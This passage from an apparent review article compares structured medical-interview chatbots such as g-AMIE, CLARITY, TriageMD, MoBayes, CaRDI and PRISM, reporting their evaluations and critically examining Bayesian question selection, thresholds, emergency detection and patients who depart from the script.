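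| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

The guardrail checked every reply, but raters still found possible advice in six of g-AMIE's 60 consultations. In one, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Raters found definite advice in none of the 60, compared with 5% of consultations with nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 15% of those with doctors. With only 60 consultations, g-AMIE's true rate of definite advice could still be almost 5%. Only one rater judged each consultation, and given the students' disagreements,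 another might have judged differently.

The comparison with doctors is weak evidence about whether g-AMIE or doctors follow rules better in practice. Doctors learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and are used to giving advice, and those in the trial had no special training for the task. The trial also didn't test g-AMIE without the guardrail, so it can't show how much the second model helped beyond the instructions alone.

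g-AMIE was good at avoiding a forbidden topic but less reliable at asking important questions. Each scenario had a list of ten red-flag items to cover. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average, and the two groups of clinicians covered 40.0% and 51.7%. Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician wouldn't ask about every item. Still, the stages could not prevent omissions, because g-AMIE moved on when it judged that it had enough information, with no program to check a list of required questions.

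The ban on individual recommendations could be dangerous in an emergency. A literal reading of the definition would forbid g-AMIE from telling a parent to take a breathless child to hospital, and the physician might read the conversation too late. Reviewing physicians asked for more options than approving a message or requesting a follow-up, including a direct way to arrange emergency care. A clinic would need to exempt emergencies from the ban, and some part of the system would have to recognise them.

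### What the physician's review adds

Physicians took about 40% less time to review g-AMIE's cases than complete text consultations had taken in an earlier study. They also didn't have to watch the consultations live, unlike the supervisors in the clinic study by Brodeur and colleagues. But g-AMIE's notes were long and took slightly more time to review than the human clinicians' notes. In interviews, reviewers described the editing as mentally demanding.

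The edits did not reliably improve the results. Across all three groups, reviewers thought about 40% of the sections needed a clinically significant change. But the independent panel found that edits to g-AMIE's cases left the quality of the diagnosis unchanged or made it worse in 93.3% of scenarios, including 21.7% where they made it worse. In 43.3% of scenarios, the panel thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately. Edits did tend to improve recommendations for follow-up care, and reviewers consistently corrected invented or misstated facts. In one such error, g-AMIE had missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

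This result may be partly statistical, because good diagnoses have more room to get worse than poor ones. It may also reflect disagreement between reviewers and panel members, and the reviewers had no training in the task. Still, a clinic can't assume that physician review will remove a chatbot's mistakes. Review does ensure that a named person accepts responsibility for every diagnosis or treatment plan before it goes out, and code can enforce this by withholding the message until the physician approves it. Alphabet paid for the study and employed all its authors.

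### CLARITY

CLARITY, a Russian system that directs patients to specialists, has had far more users. *CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025) describes a state machine with six states: starting the conversation, collecting information, suggesting diagnoses and a specialist, blocking prohibited topics, handling emergencies, and answering other questions. The language model GigaChat writes the text, and small trained classifiers help decide when to change state. One estimates whether the system has enough information to make a referral. Another checks for emergencies using both the words of the conversation and GigaChat's own assessment.

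GigaChat proposes five questions, the program discards any that are too similar to earlier ones, and a classifier picks the most relevant of the rest. As with the learned policies, a reviewer can see the candidate questions but not why the classifier picked one over the others.

The developers ran two pilots on a national telehealth platform.

| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,534 | 55,856 |
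| Ended with possible diagnoses and a referral | 62.1% | 54.7% |

In the first pilot, consultations averaged two minutes and 13 seconds. In tests, CLARITY's first choice of specialist matched the experts' label 77% of the time. Among users, 18.2% found the consultation fully useful, 54.5% found it partly useful, and 31% said it had asked too few questions. The classifier that ends the questioning may sometimes do so too early, but the developers had not yet investigated the cause. They also did not track what happened to the patients.

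CLARITY's emergency state is the clearest example of where an enforced rule can fail. Once in this state, CLARITY follows a fixed protocol, but the detector that triggers the state found only 49% of emergencies in the test set. The developers estimate that about 7% of conversations are urgent. At that rate, in 10,000 conversations the detector would catch about 340 emergencies, miss about 360, and raise about 190 false alarms.

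The developers chose this setting because every alert goes to a physician on call, and more alerts would overwhelm the staff. All users also receive a standard questionnaire about red-flag symptoms, which may catch some of the missed cases. In practice, the system flagged 7.4% of conversations. The developers compare this favourably with emergency department statistics, but a similar rate doesn't show that the system flagged the right patients. Several authors work for companies in the Sber group, which is behind both CLARITY and GigaChat.

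### Question trees from clinical guidelines

Other designs take the order of the questions from published medical guidance. In *CPGPrompt* (2026), a program works through a decision tree derived from a guideline and asks a language model one narrow question about the patient's case at each branch, such as whether the patient has a thunderclap headache. A yes leads to a fixed action, in this case referral to an emergency department, and a no leads to the next branch. If a guideline requires two of four criteria, for example, the model judges each criterion separately and the program counts how many are met. The log contains every question, answer and branch, so an investigator can find where a case went wrong.

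TriageMD uses medical flowcharts to guide its conversations with patients. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, converted 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association family guide into graphs. A language model picks the chart that fits the patient's complaint. Another model checks whether each reply is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether the answer is yes or no, and whether it is uncertain. The program moves to the next question only after a definite yes or no. A clinic can change the advice by editing a chart.

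With simulated patients, TriageMD chose the right chart for 84.66% of opening statements and handled 99.10% of 37,200 replies acceptably. The second figure counts staying on the same question as acceptable, so it is less impressive than it looks. When replies were vague, the system was both certain and correct only 23% of the time, and would usually have had to ask the patient to confirm. Asking for confirmation is safe but could frustrate a worried parent.

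Both steps also have to succeed. If a chart took six questions, and each had an independent 0.9% chance of an unacceptable result, the system would choose the right chart and follow it correctly in about 80% of cases. Most of the failures would come from choosing the wrong chart. Some wrong charts would still lead to reasonable advice, but the system cannot detect when it is using one. If no chart fits, it tells the patient to seek medical attention.

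Reis, Henriques and colleagues (2025), in *Using Medical Algorithms for Task-Oriented Dialogue in LLM-Based Medical Interviews*, use guidance more loosely. They extracted questions from 1,020 diagnostic algorithms in the journal *American Family Physician* and selected 11 general ones to start interviews in an emergency department. After each answer, a language model either closes the topic or adds its own follow-up questions to the graph. The clinic therefore knows only the opening questions in advance. Each question drawn from the algorithms comes with a medical justification for doctors to read, which transcripts usually lack. In the only evaluation so far, five physicians found the system easy to use.

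The system in *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* ends an interview only when it has covered every mandatory question or met a stopping rule from the guideline. The researchers built its tree for coronary heart disease from guidelines and 256 recorded hospital conversations. They used the system to generate 9,714 artificial conversations as training data for other chatbots, but have not used it with patients. A chatbot trained to imitate these conversations may still skip a mandatory question unless the tree runs alongside it.

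## Leaving the clinical decision to a separate module

In g-AMIE and most other staged chatbots, a language model still makes clinical judgements, such as whether it has asked enough questions or which diseases remain possible. A stricter design leaves those judgements to a separate module, which uses a table of diseases and symptoms to choose each question and reach the conclusion. The language model only interprets the patient's messages and words the questions.

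### MEDCOD

MEDCOD, the history-taking system that Compton and colleagues developed at Curai, leaves the clinical decision to a separate module. For each link between a finding and a disease, its knowledge base stores how strongly the two are associated and how often patients with the disease have the finding. A program uses these numbers to rank the possible diseases and pick the next finding to ask about.

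If the program picked fast breathing as the next finding to ask about for the coughing child, a classifier would choose one of four tones (affirmative, empathetic, apologetic or neutral) based on the last question, the parent's answer and the new finding. The text generator might then write, "I'm sorry to hear that. Is he breathing faster than usual?"

The team had GPT-3 rephrase questions written by experts to teach the generator varied wording. Medical professionals accepted 78% of the rephrased questions. They rejected "Are you sleepy?", for example, because it refers to the present moment, while the finding is sleepiness throughout the day.

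Five medical professionals compared MEDCOD with a version that was trained on only one expert-written question for each finding. They played patients with 30 common complaints and gave both versions the same answers. They preferred MEDCOD in 54.4% of 90 paired conversations, preferred the other version in 17.8%, and had no preference in the rest. In a separate test of single questions, MEDCOD scored much higher for empathy (3.89 against 2.77 out of 5) and slightly lower for medical accuracy (4.87 against 4.96).

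Both versions used the same program to pick findings, so these results are only about wording. The study didn't measure whether the questions led to correct diagnoses, and no real patients took part.

### How MoBayes works

Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MOBAYES*, apply the same division of labour to diagnosis. Their system, MoBayes, has a table with a starting probability for each disease and the probability of each possible answer among patients with that disease. It processes a conversation in four steps:

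1. **Reading the answer.** A language model extracts all the symptoms it can find in the patient's opening message. After that, the system treats each reply only as an answer to the last question. Simple text patterns handle a clear yes or no. For other replies, the language model picks one of the allowed answers and one of five confidence labels, which a fixed list converts into a weight *c*. A clear answer has a weight of 1, and "I think so" has a weight of 0.5.
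2. **Updating the probabilities.** The module recalculates the probability of every disease.
3. **Choosing a question.** The module calculates how much each remaining question should reduce uncertainty, and picks the one with the largest expected reduction. The language model words it without access to the probabilities, although it receives a rough confidence level so that it can adjust its tone.
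4. **Committing or abstaining.** After a minimum number of questions, the system names the leading disease as soon as its probability reaches a threshold τ. If no disease has reached τ when the questions run out, the system abstains.

The update in step 2 is a version of Bayes' rule:

$$b'(d) \propto b(d)\,\bigl[\,c\,P(v \mid d) + (1-c)\,\bigr]$$

Here *b*(*d*) is the current probability of disease *d*, *b*′(*d*) is the new one, and *P*(*v* | *d*) is the probability of answer *v* in a patient with that disease. The symbol ∝ means the module then rescales the results to add up to 1. When *c* = 1, this is ordinary Bayes' rule, and when *c* is near 0, the answer has almost no effect.

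Step 3 uses expected information gain:

$$\text{EIG}(f) = H(b) - \sum_{v} P(v)\,H(b_{f=v}), \qquad H(b) = -\sum_{d} b(d)\log_2 b(d)$$

*H* measures uncertainty in bits, so two equally likely diseases give one bit. *P*(*v*) is the probability of getting answer *v* to a question about finding *f*, and *b* with the subscript *f* = *v* is the belief state that would result from that answer. The module therefore computes the belief state for each possible answer before it asks a question.

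### An example with two diseases

Suppose the table contains only a cold and pneumonia, with these invented numbers:

| | Cold | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of fast breathing | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Probability of high fever | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The starting uncertainty is 0.72 bits. The parent would say yes to fast breathing with a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22. A yes would raise the probability of pneumonia to 0.14 / 0.22, or about 0.64, and a no would lower it to about 0.08. The same calculation for fever completes the comparison:

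| Question | Probability of yes | Pneumonia after yes | Pneumonia after no | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.21 bits |
| High fever | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.08 bits |

The module asks about breathing first. If the parent answers yes to this question and then to one about high fever, pneumonia scores 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.084 and a cold scores 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.016. After rescaling, pneumonia has a probability of 0.84. With a threshold of 0.8 the system can name pneumonia, but with a threshold of 0.9 it has to ask more questions or abstain.

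A vague answer changes the result considerably. If the parent replies "I think so" to the question about breathing, *c* is 0.5 and pneumonia rises only to 0.28. A definite yes to high fever then brings it to 0.54, which is below both thresholds.

Anyone with the table can repeat this calculation, change one answer and see exactly what the module would have asked or concluded instead. Because the calculation selected the question, it is a faithful explanation of this step. The audits rarely found language models' written reasoning to be faithful.

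### Accuracy and coverage

A clinic can raise the threshold to get fewer but more reliable diagnoses, without retraining. Curai's classifier had a similar setting, but this threshold applies to the probability of a disease. Kesmen and colleagues tested thresholds on 50 simulated patients with six versions of MoBayes, each using a different language model. The table shows two of these versions.

| Threshold | GPT-5.4-nano: patients diagnosed | Of those, correct | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: patients diagnosed | Of those, correct |
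|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 78% | 100% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 81% | 96% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 82% | 86% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 86% | 64% | 88% |
| 0.95 | 64% | 88% | 58% | 97% |

In the main version, which uses GPT-5.4-nano, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.95 withheld 18 diagnoses, 7 wrong and 11 right. Four of the remaining 32 were wrong. The paper's claim that a high threshold gives almost no errors fits the Gemini version, which had one error in 29 diagnoses, but not the main version.

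These figures also come from applying different thresholds to the same finished conversations. A live system with a low threshold might stop sooner and have less evidence for its diagnosis.

For the comparisons with other systems, the researchers gave each version the threshold that produced its best combined score for coverage and accuracy. They tuned and scored the thresholds on the same 50 cases, which usually inflates a system's score, but this made almost no difference to the main version. It scored 88.0 with the tuned threshold and would have scored 87.6 without one.

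The bigger problem is that the chosen value was only 0.2. At that setting, MoBayes can name a disease even when it calculates an 80% chance that the diagnosis is wrong. The combined score weights coverage and accuracy equally, so it favours a system that diagnoses nearly everyone. The headline results are therefore weak evidence of how MoBayes would perform at a cautious setting.

The thresholds are also hard to interpret because the probabilities seem too high. If the probabilities were accurate, at least 95% of the diagnoses above a threshold of 0.95 would be correct. In five of the six versions, only 83% to 90% were correct. Each percentage is based on only about 25 to 32 patients, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

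A threshold for the leading disease is also a crude way to control how cautious the system is. In the example, a cold has a probability of 0.8 before the first question, and only the required minimum number of questions keeps a system with that threshold from diagnosing it immediately. A clinic could add the rule that Yamin and colleagues used for emergencies. If missing pneumonia is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the clinic should refer any child whose probability of pneumonia exceeds 9%. The child in the example would be referred at the start, when the probability is 20%, but not after a clear no to fast breathing lowers it to 8%. The belief state makes such a rule easy to write, but the rule can lead to wrong decisions if the probabilities are inaccurate.

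### Comparisons with other systems

Kesmen and colleagues compared MoBayes with language models that ran the whole conversation themselves. Two of their three patient simulators used cases from DDXPlus, a large collection of artificial patients, and the third came from AgentClinic, a test based on medical exam questions. The table shows the share of patients whose leading diagnosis was correct, with 50 patients in each column.

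| System | DDXPlus, PatientSim | DDXPlus, MEDDxAgent simulator | AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoBayes with GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 80% | 76% |
| MoBayes with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74% | 84% | 78% |
| MoBayes with GPT-OSS-20B | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 60% | 58% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 60% | 60% | 66% |

With either of the first two small models, MoBayes beat much larger models. It cost about 1.4 cents per conversation with GPT-5.4-nano, compared with 20 cents for GPT-5.4 and 25 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But with the weakest small model, it was no better than the large models and often worse. The language component therefore affects the diagnosis considerably, even though it doesn't select the diagnosis itself.

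Much of the advantage on DDXPlus may come from the table. *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) contains about 1.3 million synthetic patients with 49 diseases, all related to coughs, sore throats and breathing problems. MoBayes drew its probabilities from about a million of these patients, and the test patients came from the same generator. The large models had neither these statistics nor a list of the 49 possible diseases.

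Fansi Tchango and colleagues also discarded any generated patient whose disease was missing from a commercial diagnostic program's list of possibilities. This removed some difficult cases that a real clinic would still have to deal with.

Kesmen and colleagues also compared MoBayes with earlier methods in a test with 100 patients per column, using GPT-5.4-nano for every method. "Listed diseases" means the model received the names of the possible diseases. "Bayesian prompt" means the model was told to state probabilities and update them in its written reasoning. MEDDxAgent divides the work among several AI agents.

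| Method | DDXPlus, PatientSim | DDXPlus, MEDDxAgent simulator | AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoBayes | 82% | 81% | 70% |
| Listed diseases | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| Bayesian prompt | 60% | 41% | 63% |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 52% | 41% | 71% |
| MEDDxAgent, recommended version | 45% | 56% | 71% |
| MEDDxAgent, without literature search | 41% | 39% | 80% |

A list of the diseases alone doesn't explain MoBayes's lead on DDXPlus. Telling a small model to use Bayesian reasoning was not enough either, though the model also lacked the table that makes such reasoning accurate.

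On AgentClinic, a version of MEDDxAgent scored ten points higher than MoBayes. AgentClinic has no large set of labelled patients, so GPT-5.4-nano wrote MoBayes's table. Without statistics from closely matching patients, MoBayes was about as accurate as an ordinary chain of thought. Its accuracy also varied, from 76% on the first 50 cases to 64% on the next 50.

### A table written by a language model

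To separate the design from the data, Kesmen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a table for 18 diseases and estimate how often patients with each disease have each symptom. A program used these estimates to generate the test patients. The researchers then repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.1. The results table gives the share of correct leading diagnoses for 50 test patients per model.

| System | GPT-5.4 table and patients | Gemini 3.1 table and patients |
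|---|---|---|
| MoBayes with a small model | 70% | 64% |
| The same small model alone | 52% | 62% |
| The large model alone | 72% | 70% |
| The table with every finding entered correctly | 76% | 74% |

The paper concludes that MoBayes still outperforms the stand-alone model when both draw on the same model's knowledge. Its figures don't support this, because the large model was slightly ahead in both experiments and also led on the combined score for coverage and accuracy, by 84 to 83 and by 83 to 78. The results support the narrower conclusion that a table can bring a small model close to a large one at roughly a tenth of the cost per token. The gain was 18 points for the small GPT model but only 2 for the small Gemini model.

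The researchers then tested each model's table on patients generated by the other model. Accuracy fell from 70% to 52% with GPT-5.4's table and from 64% to 42% with Gemini's. The two tables gave similar probabilities for the symptoms they shared (a correlation of 0.93), but only 45 symptoms had matching names, out of 160 in one table and 89 in the other, and MoBayes ignored the rest.

One of the design's main attractions is that the table can be replaced for a new population without retraining. The swap shows that accuracy then depends heavily on whether the new table covers what patients report.

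### Misread answers

Kesmen and colleagues describe the record of each conversation as fully auditable. This is true of the calculation, but it depends on entries that a language model may have produced. In the two-disease example, if the system records the parent's no to fast breathing as a yes, the probability of pneumonia rises to 0.64 instead of falling to 0.08. If the child has a high fever, the probability then reaches 0.84 instead of 0.20. The arithmetic is right at every step, so a reviewer can find the error only by comparing the entry with the parent's words.

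The researchers examined 83 wrong diagnoses from the six versions of MoBayes. In 41 of them, the system had recorded more than two symptoms that the patient didn't have. Successful conversations contained an average of 1.3 such errors, and failed ones contained 3.5. The analysis doesn't establish whether these errors occurred because the question was misleading, the simulated patient invented a symptom or the system misread the reply. In 16 cases, the table couldn't reliably distinguish the diseases even with every finding entered correctly.

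Abstention did little to prevent wrong diagnoses when patients were unclear. MoBayes still diagnosed 96% of simulated patients who were confused and forgetful, although accuracy among diagnosed patients fell from 81% to 71%. With a higher threshold for giving a diagnosis, it might have avoided some of the extra errors.

Real conversations would probably be harder to interpret. GPT-5.4-nano played the patients, and in the main version it also interpreted the difficult replies. In a sample conversation in the paper, 14 of the patient's 15 replies begin with yes or no. The opening message even uses the medical term "pleuritic chest pain", which means pain that gets worse with breathing.

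The patient in this conversation had a collapsed lung, but the third question was about the colour of a rash that nobody had mentioned. The log can show that this question had the highest information gain, though a doctor might still find it strange.

The numbers used in the calculation are also hard to check. The DDXPlus table has more than 15,000 pairs of diseases and findings (49 diseases and 314 findings). A doctor can look up any pair but could hardly review them all. When a language model has written the table, the log may include a probability of 0.7 for fast breathing in pneumonia but not the source of that number.

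### Unlisted diseases and volunteered facts

MoBayes can name only diseases in its table, a limitation that Kesmen and colleagues acknowledge. Abstention, which they describe as a safety valve, works only if the evidence fits none of the listed diseases well. A child with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may also have fast breathing and a high fever. If the table contains only a cold and pneumonia, the system will still give pneumonia a probability of 0.84. A larger table reduces this risk, but the probabilities always add up to 1 across the listed diseases.

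The system also ignores facts that patients volunteer after their opening message. In the sample conversation, the patient called the pain "heartbreaking" while answering a question about something else. Three questions later, the system asked whether the pain was heartbreaking. This repetition was harmless, but if a parent answered the question about breathing with "no, but he'll hardly drink", MoBayes would record only the "no" and might never ask about drinking.

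A language model that runs the whole conversation receives that sentence in full, although it may not act on it. A developer could give MoBayes the same information by extracting symptoms from every reply, as the system already does with the opening message. This would probably catch more facts but also create more chances for false entries.

### Symptoms that occur together

MoBayes multiplies the probabilities of separate symptoms, which assumes that the symptoms are unrelated among patients with the same disease. This assumption, called conditional independence, keeps the table small but is often wrong. For example, fever itself makes children breathe faster. Suppose 30% of children with a cold and a high fever breathe fast, while the figure for all children with a cold is still 10%. If nothing else in the example changes, the correct probability of pneumonia after two yes answers is 0.64,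 but MoBayes calculates 0.84. With a threshold of 0.8, it would name pneumonia when it should have kept asking questions.

*A Causal Bayesian Model for the Diagnosis of Appendicitis* (2013) cites simulations from 1983 suggesting that assuming independence leaves the ranking of diseases unchanged but makes probabilities above 0.5 too high and those below 0.5 too low. These errors matter more for MoBayes than for a system that only ranks diseases, because MoBayes uses the probabilities to decide when to stop and whether to abstain.

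Tests on DDXPlus can hardly reveal the weakness, because its artificial patients largely satisfy the assumption that real patients would violate. Fansi Tchango and colleagues lacked data on how symptoms occur together, so their generator mostly drew each symptom independently, given the patient's disease, age and sex. The program that created patients from the language models' tables also drew symptoms independently. False entries probably inflated the probabilities in the threshold test more than symptoms that occur together did, so the problem could be worse with real patients.

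Developers can correct such probabilities afterwards. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) fits a correction curve to a model's predictions for one group of patients, then tests the corrected probabilities on others. A clinic would need real cases with known diagnoses to do this for a chatbot. Because the correction would apply to patients on average, it might not help a particular child whose two symptoms have the same cause. Kesmen and colleagues note that a richer model of the links between symptoms could replace the current one, but it would require more complex calculations and a larger table.

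### Dangerous diseases and several diseases at once

Information gain treats all uncertainty alike. A question that separates two mild infections can therefore come before one that checks for something rare and dangerous. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, built a system called CaRDI that instead chooses questions to reduce the expected harm of its final answer. That answer consists of a main diagnosis and a list of alternatives, and the loss is:

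$$L = \lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y} \neq Y\} + (1-\lambda)\,\Omega$$

The first term counts a wrong main diagnosis, where *ŷ* is the system's diagnosis and *Y* the correct one. Ω is the share of plausible diseases missing from the list of alternatives, with severe diseases counting double in the main experiment. λ sets the balance between the two terms. CaRDI estimates this loss during the conversation and adds a safety margin based on its errors in earlier cases. It asks another question only if the expected reduction in loss outweighs the burden of asking.

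Zhou and colleagues compared this goal with reducing uncertainty in tests on DDXPlus patients, keeping the rest of the system the same. Compared with reducing uncertainty, this goal lowered the loss by 21.5% and the rate at which the final list omitted severe diseases from 39% to 30%. The main diagnosis was correct about 96% of the time with either goal, so measuring only ordinary accuracy would have missed the improvement.

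CaRDI's final lists averaged 15 diseases out of 49, and lists that long would be of limited use to a parent or a busy doctor. The system also received recorded answers, so it never had to interpret a sentence. It too assumes that symptoms are independent.

MoBayes's disease probabilities must also add up to 1, so evidence for an ear infection lowers the probability of pneumonia, although a child can have both. Giving MoBayes a different goal wouldn't fix this limitation. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes several of MoBayes's developers, tested six recent language models on artificial patients with one to four conditions. No model identified the complete set of conditions in more than 10% of conversations.

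For some patients with respiratory diseases, the team also compared GPT-5.6 with a decision tree that always chose the question most likely to reduce uncertainty about the patient's full set of diseases. GPT-5.6 asked more questions, gained less information from each one and identified the full set less often. Even with the patient's full record, it often missed one of the patient's two diseases, while a simple classifier found both in most cases.

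This is good evidence for a separate module, because GPT-5.6 did poorly at both choosing questions and reaching a conclusion. But the tree probably relied on statistics for these artificial patients that GPT-5.6 didn't have, and both chose their questions from a fixed menu, which avoided misread answers. A module for sets of diseases would also have to consider many more possibilities. Since 49 diseases can form 1,176 pairs and 18,424 groups of three, developers would have to find a compact way to represent them.

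## Patients who do not follow the expected order

A chatbot with a structured policy usually asks about one thing, receives an answer and moves on. Suppose it has just asked a parent whether their coughing child is breathing faster than usual, and the parent writes, "Can I give him the antibiotics his sister had left over? He's got a rash now too." The parent has skipped the question, asked another one and reported a symptom the chatbot hadn't asked about.

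The rash should change the order of the questions. In a child with a fever, a rash that doesn't fade under pressure can be a sign of a life-threatening infection. A rash can also be a reaction to a medicine, so it matters whether the child has already taken some of the antibiotics. A paediatrician would probably ask about both straight away, before returning to the breathing.

### How a fixed order goes wrong

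A question tree that waits for a yes or a no would repeat the question about breathing. A program that counts messages would treat the question as answered and might never get an answer about the child's breathing. MoBayes would ignore the rash because it ignores everything patients volunteer after their opening message. A language model that writes freely within each stage could respond to the rash, but the instructions for the next stage might then distract it, as they did in the three-model version of the therapy script.

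A developer could add a rule that checks every message for red-flag symptoms and interrupts the script when it finds one. This would work for the rash if the rule recognised it. The program would also have to store two open questions, the chatbot's about breathing and the parent's about the antibiotics, and decide which to address first. Each such exception makes the policy harder to inspect, and ease of inspection was a main reason for using a fixed order.

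### Patient initiative in 16 datasets

In November 2026, Lu and colleagues measured how often patients depart from the doctor's questions, comparing 15 public datasets of medical conversations with 5,000 consultations from a telemedicine platform. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, labelled the patients' messages for two kinds of initiative. A disclosure is a new clinical fact that the doctor had not asked about, and a redirection is a new health concern that the patient raises unprompted. The table gives the average share of patient turns that contain each.

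| Type of consultation | Datasets | Disclosure | Redirection | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, online | 5 | 32.3% | 17.8% | 39.1% |
| Simulated, online | 4 | 14.9% | 7.6% | 19.1% |
| Simulated, in person | 6 | 13.5% | 2.5% | 14.7% |
| Real, in person | 1 | 10.5% | 1.8% | 11.6% |

The parent's mention of the rash would count as a disclosure and perhaps also as a redirection. The question about antibiotics might count as neither, so these rates may understate how often patients interrupt a script.

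The difference adds up over a conversation. If each turn were independent, about 23% of patients who replied seven times would keep to the doctor's questions throughout at the simulated online rate, but only 3% would at the real rate. The true shares are probably higher, because some patients interrupt often and others hardly ever.

All five real online datasets had higher rates (34% to 45%) than the four simulated online ones (9% to 25%). Simulation may not explain the whole gap, because four of the five real online datasets are in Chinese, compared with two of the four simulated ones, and the datasets cover different health problems. The only real in-person dataset, about 30 conversations related to pancreatic cancer, had the lowest rate of the four groups. Patients may take the initiative more online because they can write whenever something occurs to them, while a doctor in the room can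 steer the conversation.

Simulated patients can be as unruly as real ones. In MedDialBench, a simulated dataset built to test models with difficult patients, patients showed initiative in 41% of their turns, so the orderly behaviour of most simulated patients is a design choice.

In the real online consultations, doctors took up 61% of the patients' initiatives in their next message, compared with 79% in the simulated online ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that doctors may select what is relevant to the diagnosis. A good policy would have to do the same, asking about a rash at once but perhaps leaving a question about the clinic's opening hours until later.

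### Policies tested only on simulated patients

Many developers tell their simulated patients not to take the initiative. The prompt in *TrustMed-RL* lets the patient open with at most two facts and forbids further details until the doctor asks. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) hides everything except basic personal details and the main complaint until the model requests the right kind of information. It strictly controls what the patient reveals so that models can be compared fairly.

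A policy trained only with simulated patients who follow the expected order has never had to keep track of a skipped question or decide whether a new symptom matters more than the current topic, so a high score with these patients doesn't show that it can do either. The symptom-table policies are the extreme case, because their simulators could only confirm or deny one named symptom at a time.

Real patients may also make part of the task easier by volunteering information. If a parent mentions a rash without being asked, the chatbot does not need to come up with the question. A policy might therefore collect more facts from real patients than it did in simulation, yet complete fewer of its required questions.

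Convincing replies are not enough to show that simulated patients behave like real ones. In *KlinikeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 30 clinicians rate conversations with simulated patients and conversations adapted from real ones, and the simulated ones received higher average ratings. But one of the three criteria was whether the patient disclosed the history progressively, so a parent who blurted out several things at once might have been rated lower.

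### How PRISM chooses a question

Lu and colleagues designed PRISM (Policy Reasoning with Inferred States for Medicine) for patients who change the subject. It collects a history for a physician who then takes over, and it runs on Qwen3-8B, a small general model with further training. After each message from the patient, it takes three steps:

1. **Estimating the stage.** PRISM calculates a probability for each stage of the consultation, such as the present illness, past history or existing test results. The stages come from a hospital's triage procedure.
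2. **Choosing an action.** It takes the likeliest stage and selects an action from that stage's list, such as asking about current medication. It then selects a narrower target, such as the name of the drug.
3. **Writing the question.** A separately trained model words the question, using the conversation, the stage and the action.

The probability of stage *s* at turn *t* is:

$$\hat{b}_t(s) = \frac{m_t(s)\, e^{\ell(s;\,h_t)}}{\sum_{s'} m_t(s')\, e^{\ell(s';\,h_t)}}$$

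Here *h*ₜ is the conversation so far, and ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the language model would write the stage's name next. The factor *m* is 1 while a stage is open and 0 once PRISM has closed it. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

PRISM recalculates these probabilities from the whole conversation, so the stages can come in any order, and mentioning the rash can change the stage immediately. But a closed stage never reopens. Suppose allergy questions belong to past history, and PRISM has already closed that stage when the parent mentions the rash and the antibiotics. The numbers below are invented.

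| Stage | Probability if all stages are open | Probability if past history is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Present illness | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Past history | 0.50 | 0 |
| Existing test results | 0.15 | 0.30 |

If all stages were open, PRISM would turn to past history and could ask about allergies, but with that stage closed it has to ask about something else. Closing the stage also raises the leading probability from 0.50 to 0.70, so a reviewer might think the system had become more certain when it had only lost its best option. Reopening a stage when new facts arrive would solve this, at the risk of more repeated questions.

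PRISM also passes only the most likely stage to the second step. If two stages had probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, the second step would choose the same action as if the more likely one were certain.

PRISM doesn't answer patients' own questions. In one of the paper's examples, a patient with kidney disease reports severe diarrhoea and asks whether the side effects of the drug tacrolimus have got worse and which tests to have. PRISM saves the questions about tests and treatment for the physician and asks which medications the patient is taking. This is sensible if a physician will reply soon. But a parent who asks about leftover antibiotics at night and gets no answer may give them to the child.

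### What PRISM's results measure

Lu and colleagues tested PRISM on 450 real consultations about nine conditions, including type 1 diabetes, lung cancer and glaucoma. They compared each action it chose with the labelled correct decision at that point.

| System | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| PRISM | 76.4% |
| MiniMax-M3, the best general model | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.0% |
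| Qwen3-8B trained end-to-end on the same consultations | 43.1% |

The last row is the closest thing in this field to a direct test of the 2022 criticism, because both systems started from the same small model and learned from the same kind of data. PRISM did far better, but it had also learned the labelling scheme from thousands of examples, and reinforcement learning had rewarded it for matching the labels. The end-to-end model had learned only to write the doctor's next question. The 33-point gap therefore combines the effect of explicit stages with the effect of training on the labels. A fairer comparison would have included a third version of Qwen3-8B, trained to predict the labelled action directly from the conversation without first estimating a stage.

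The general models had no such training either. A sensible question could count as wrong if the scheme filed it under a different heading.

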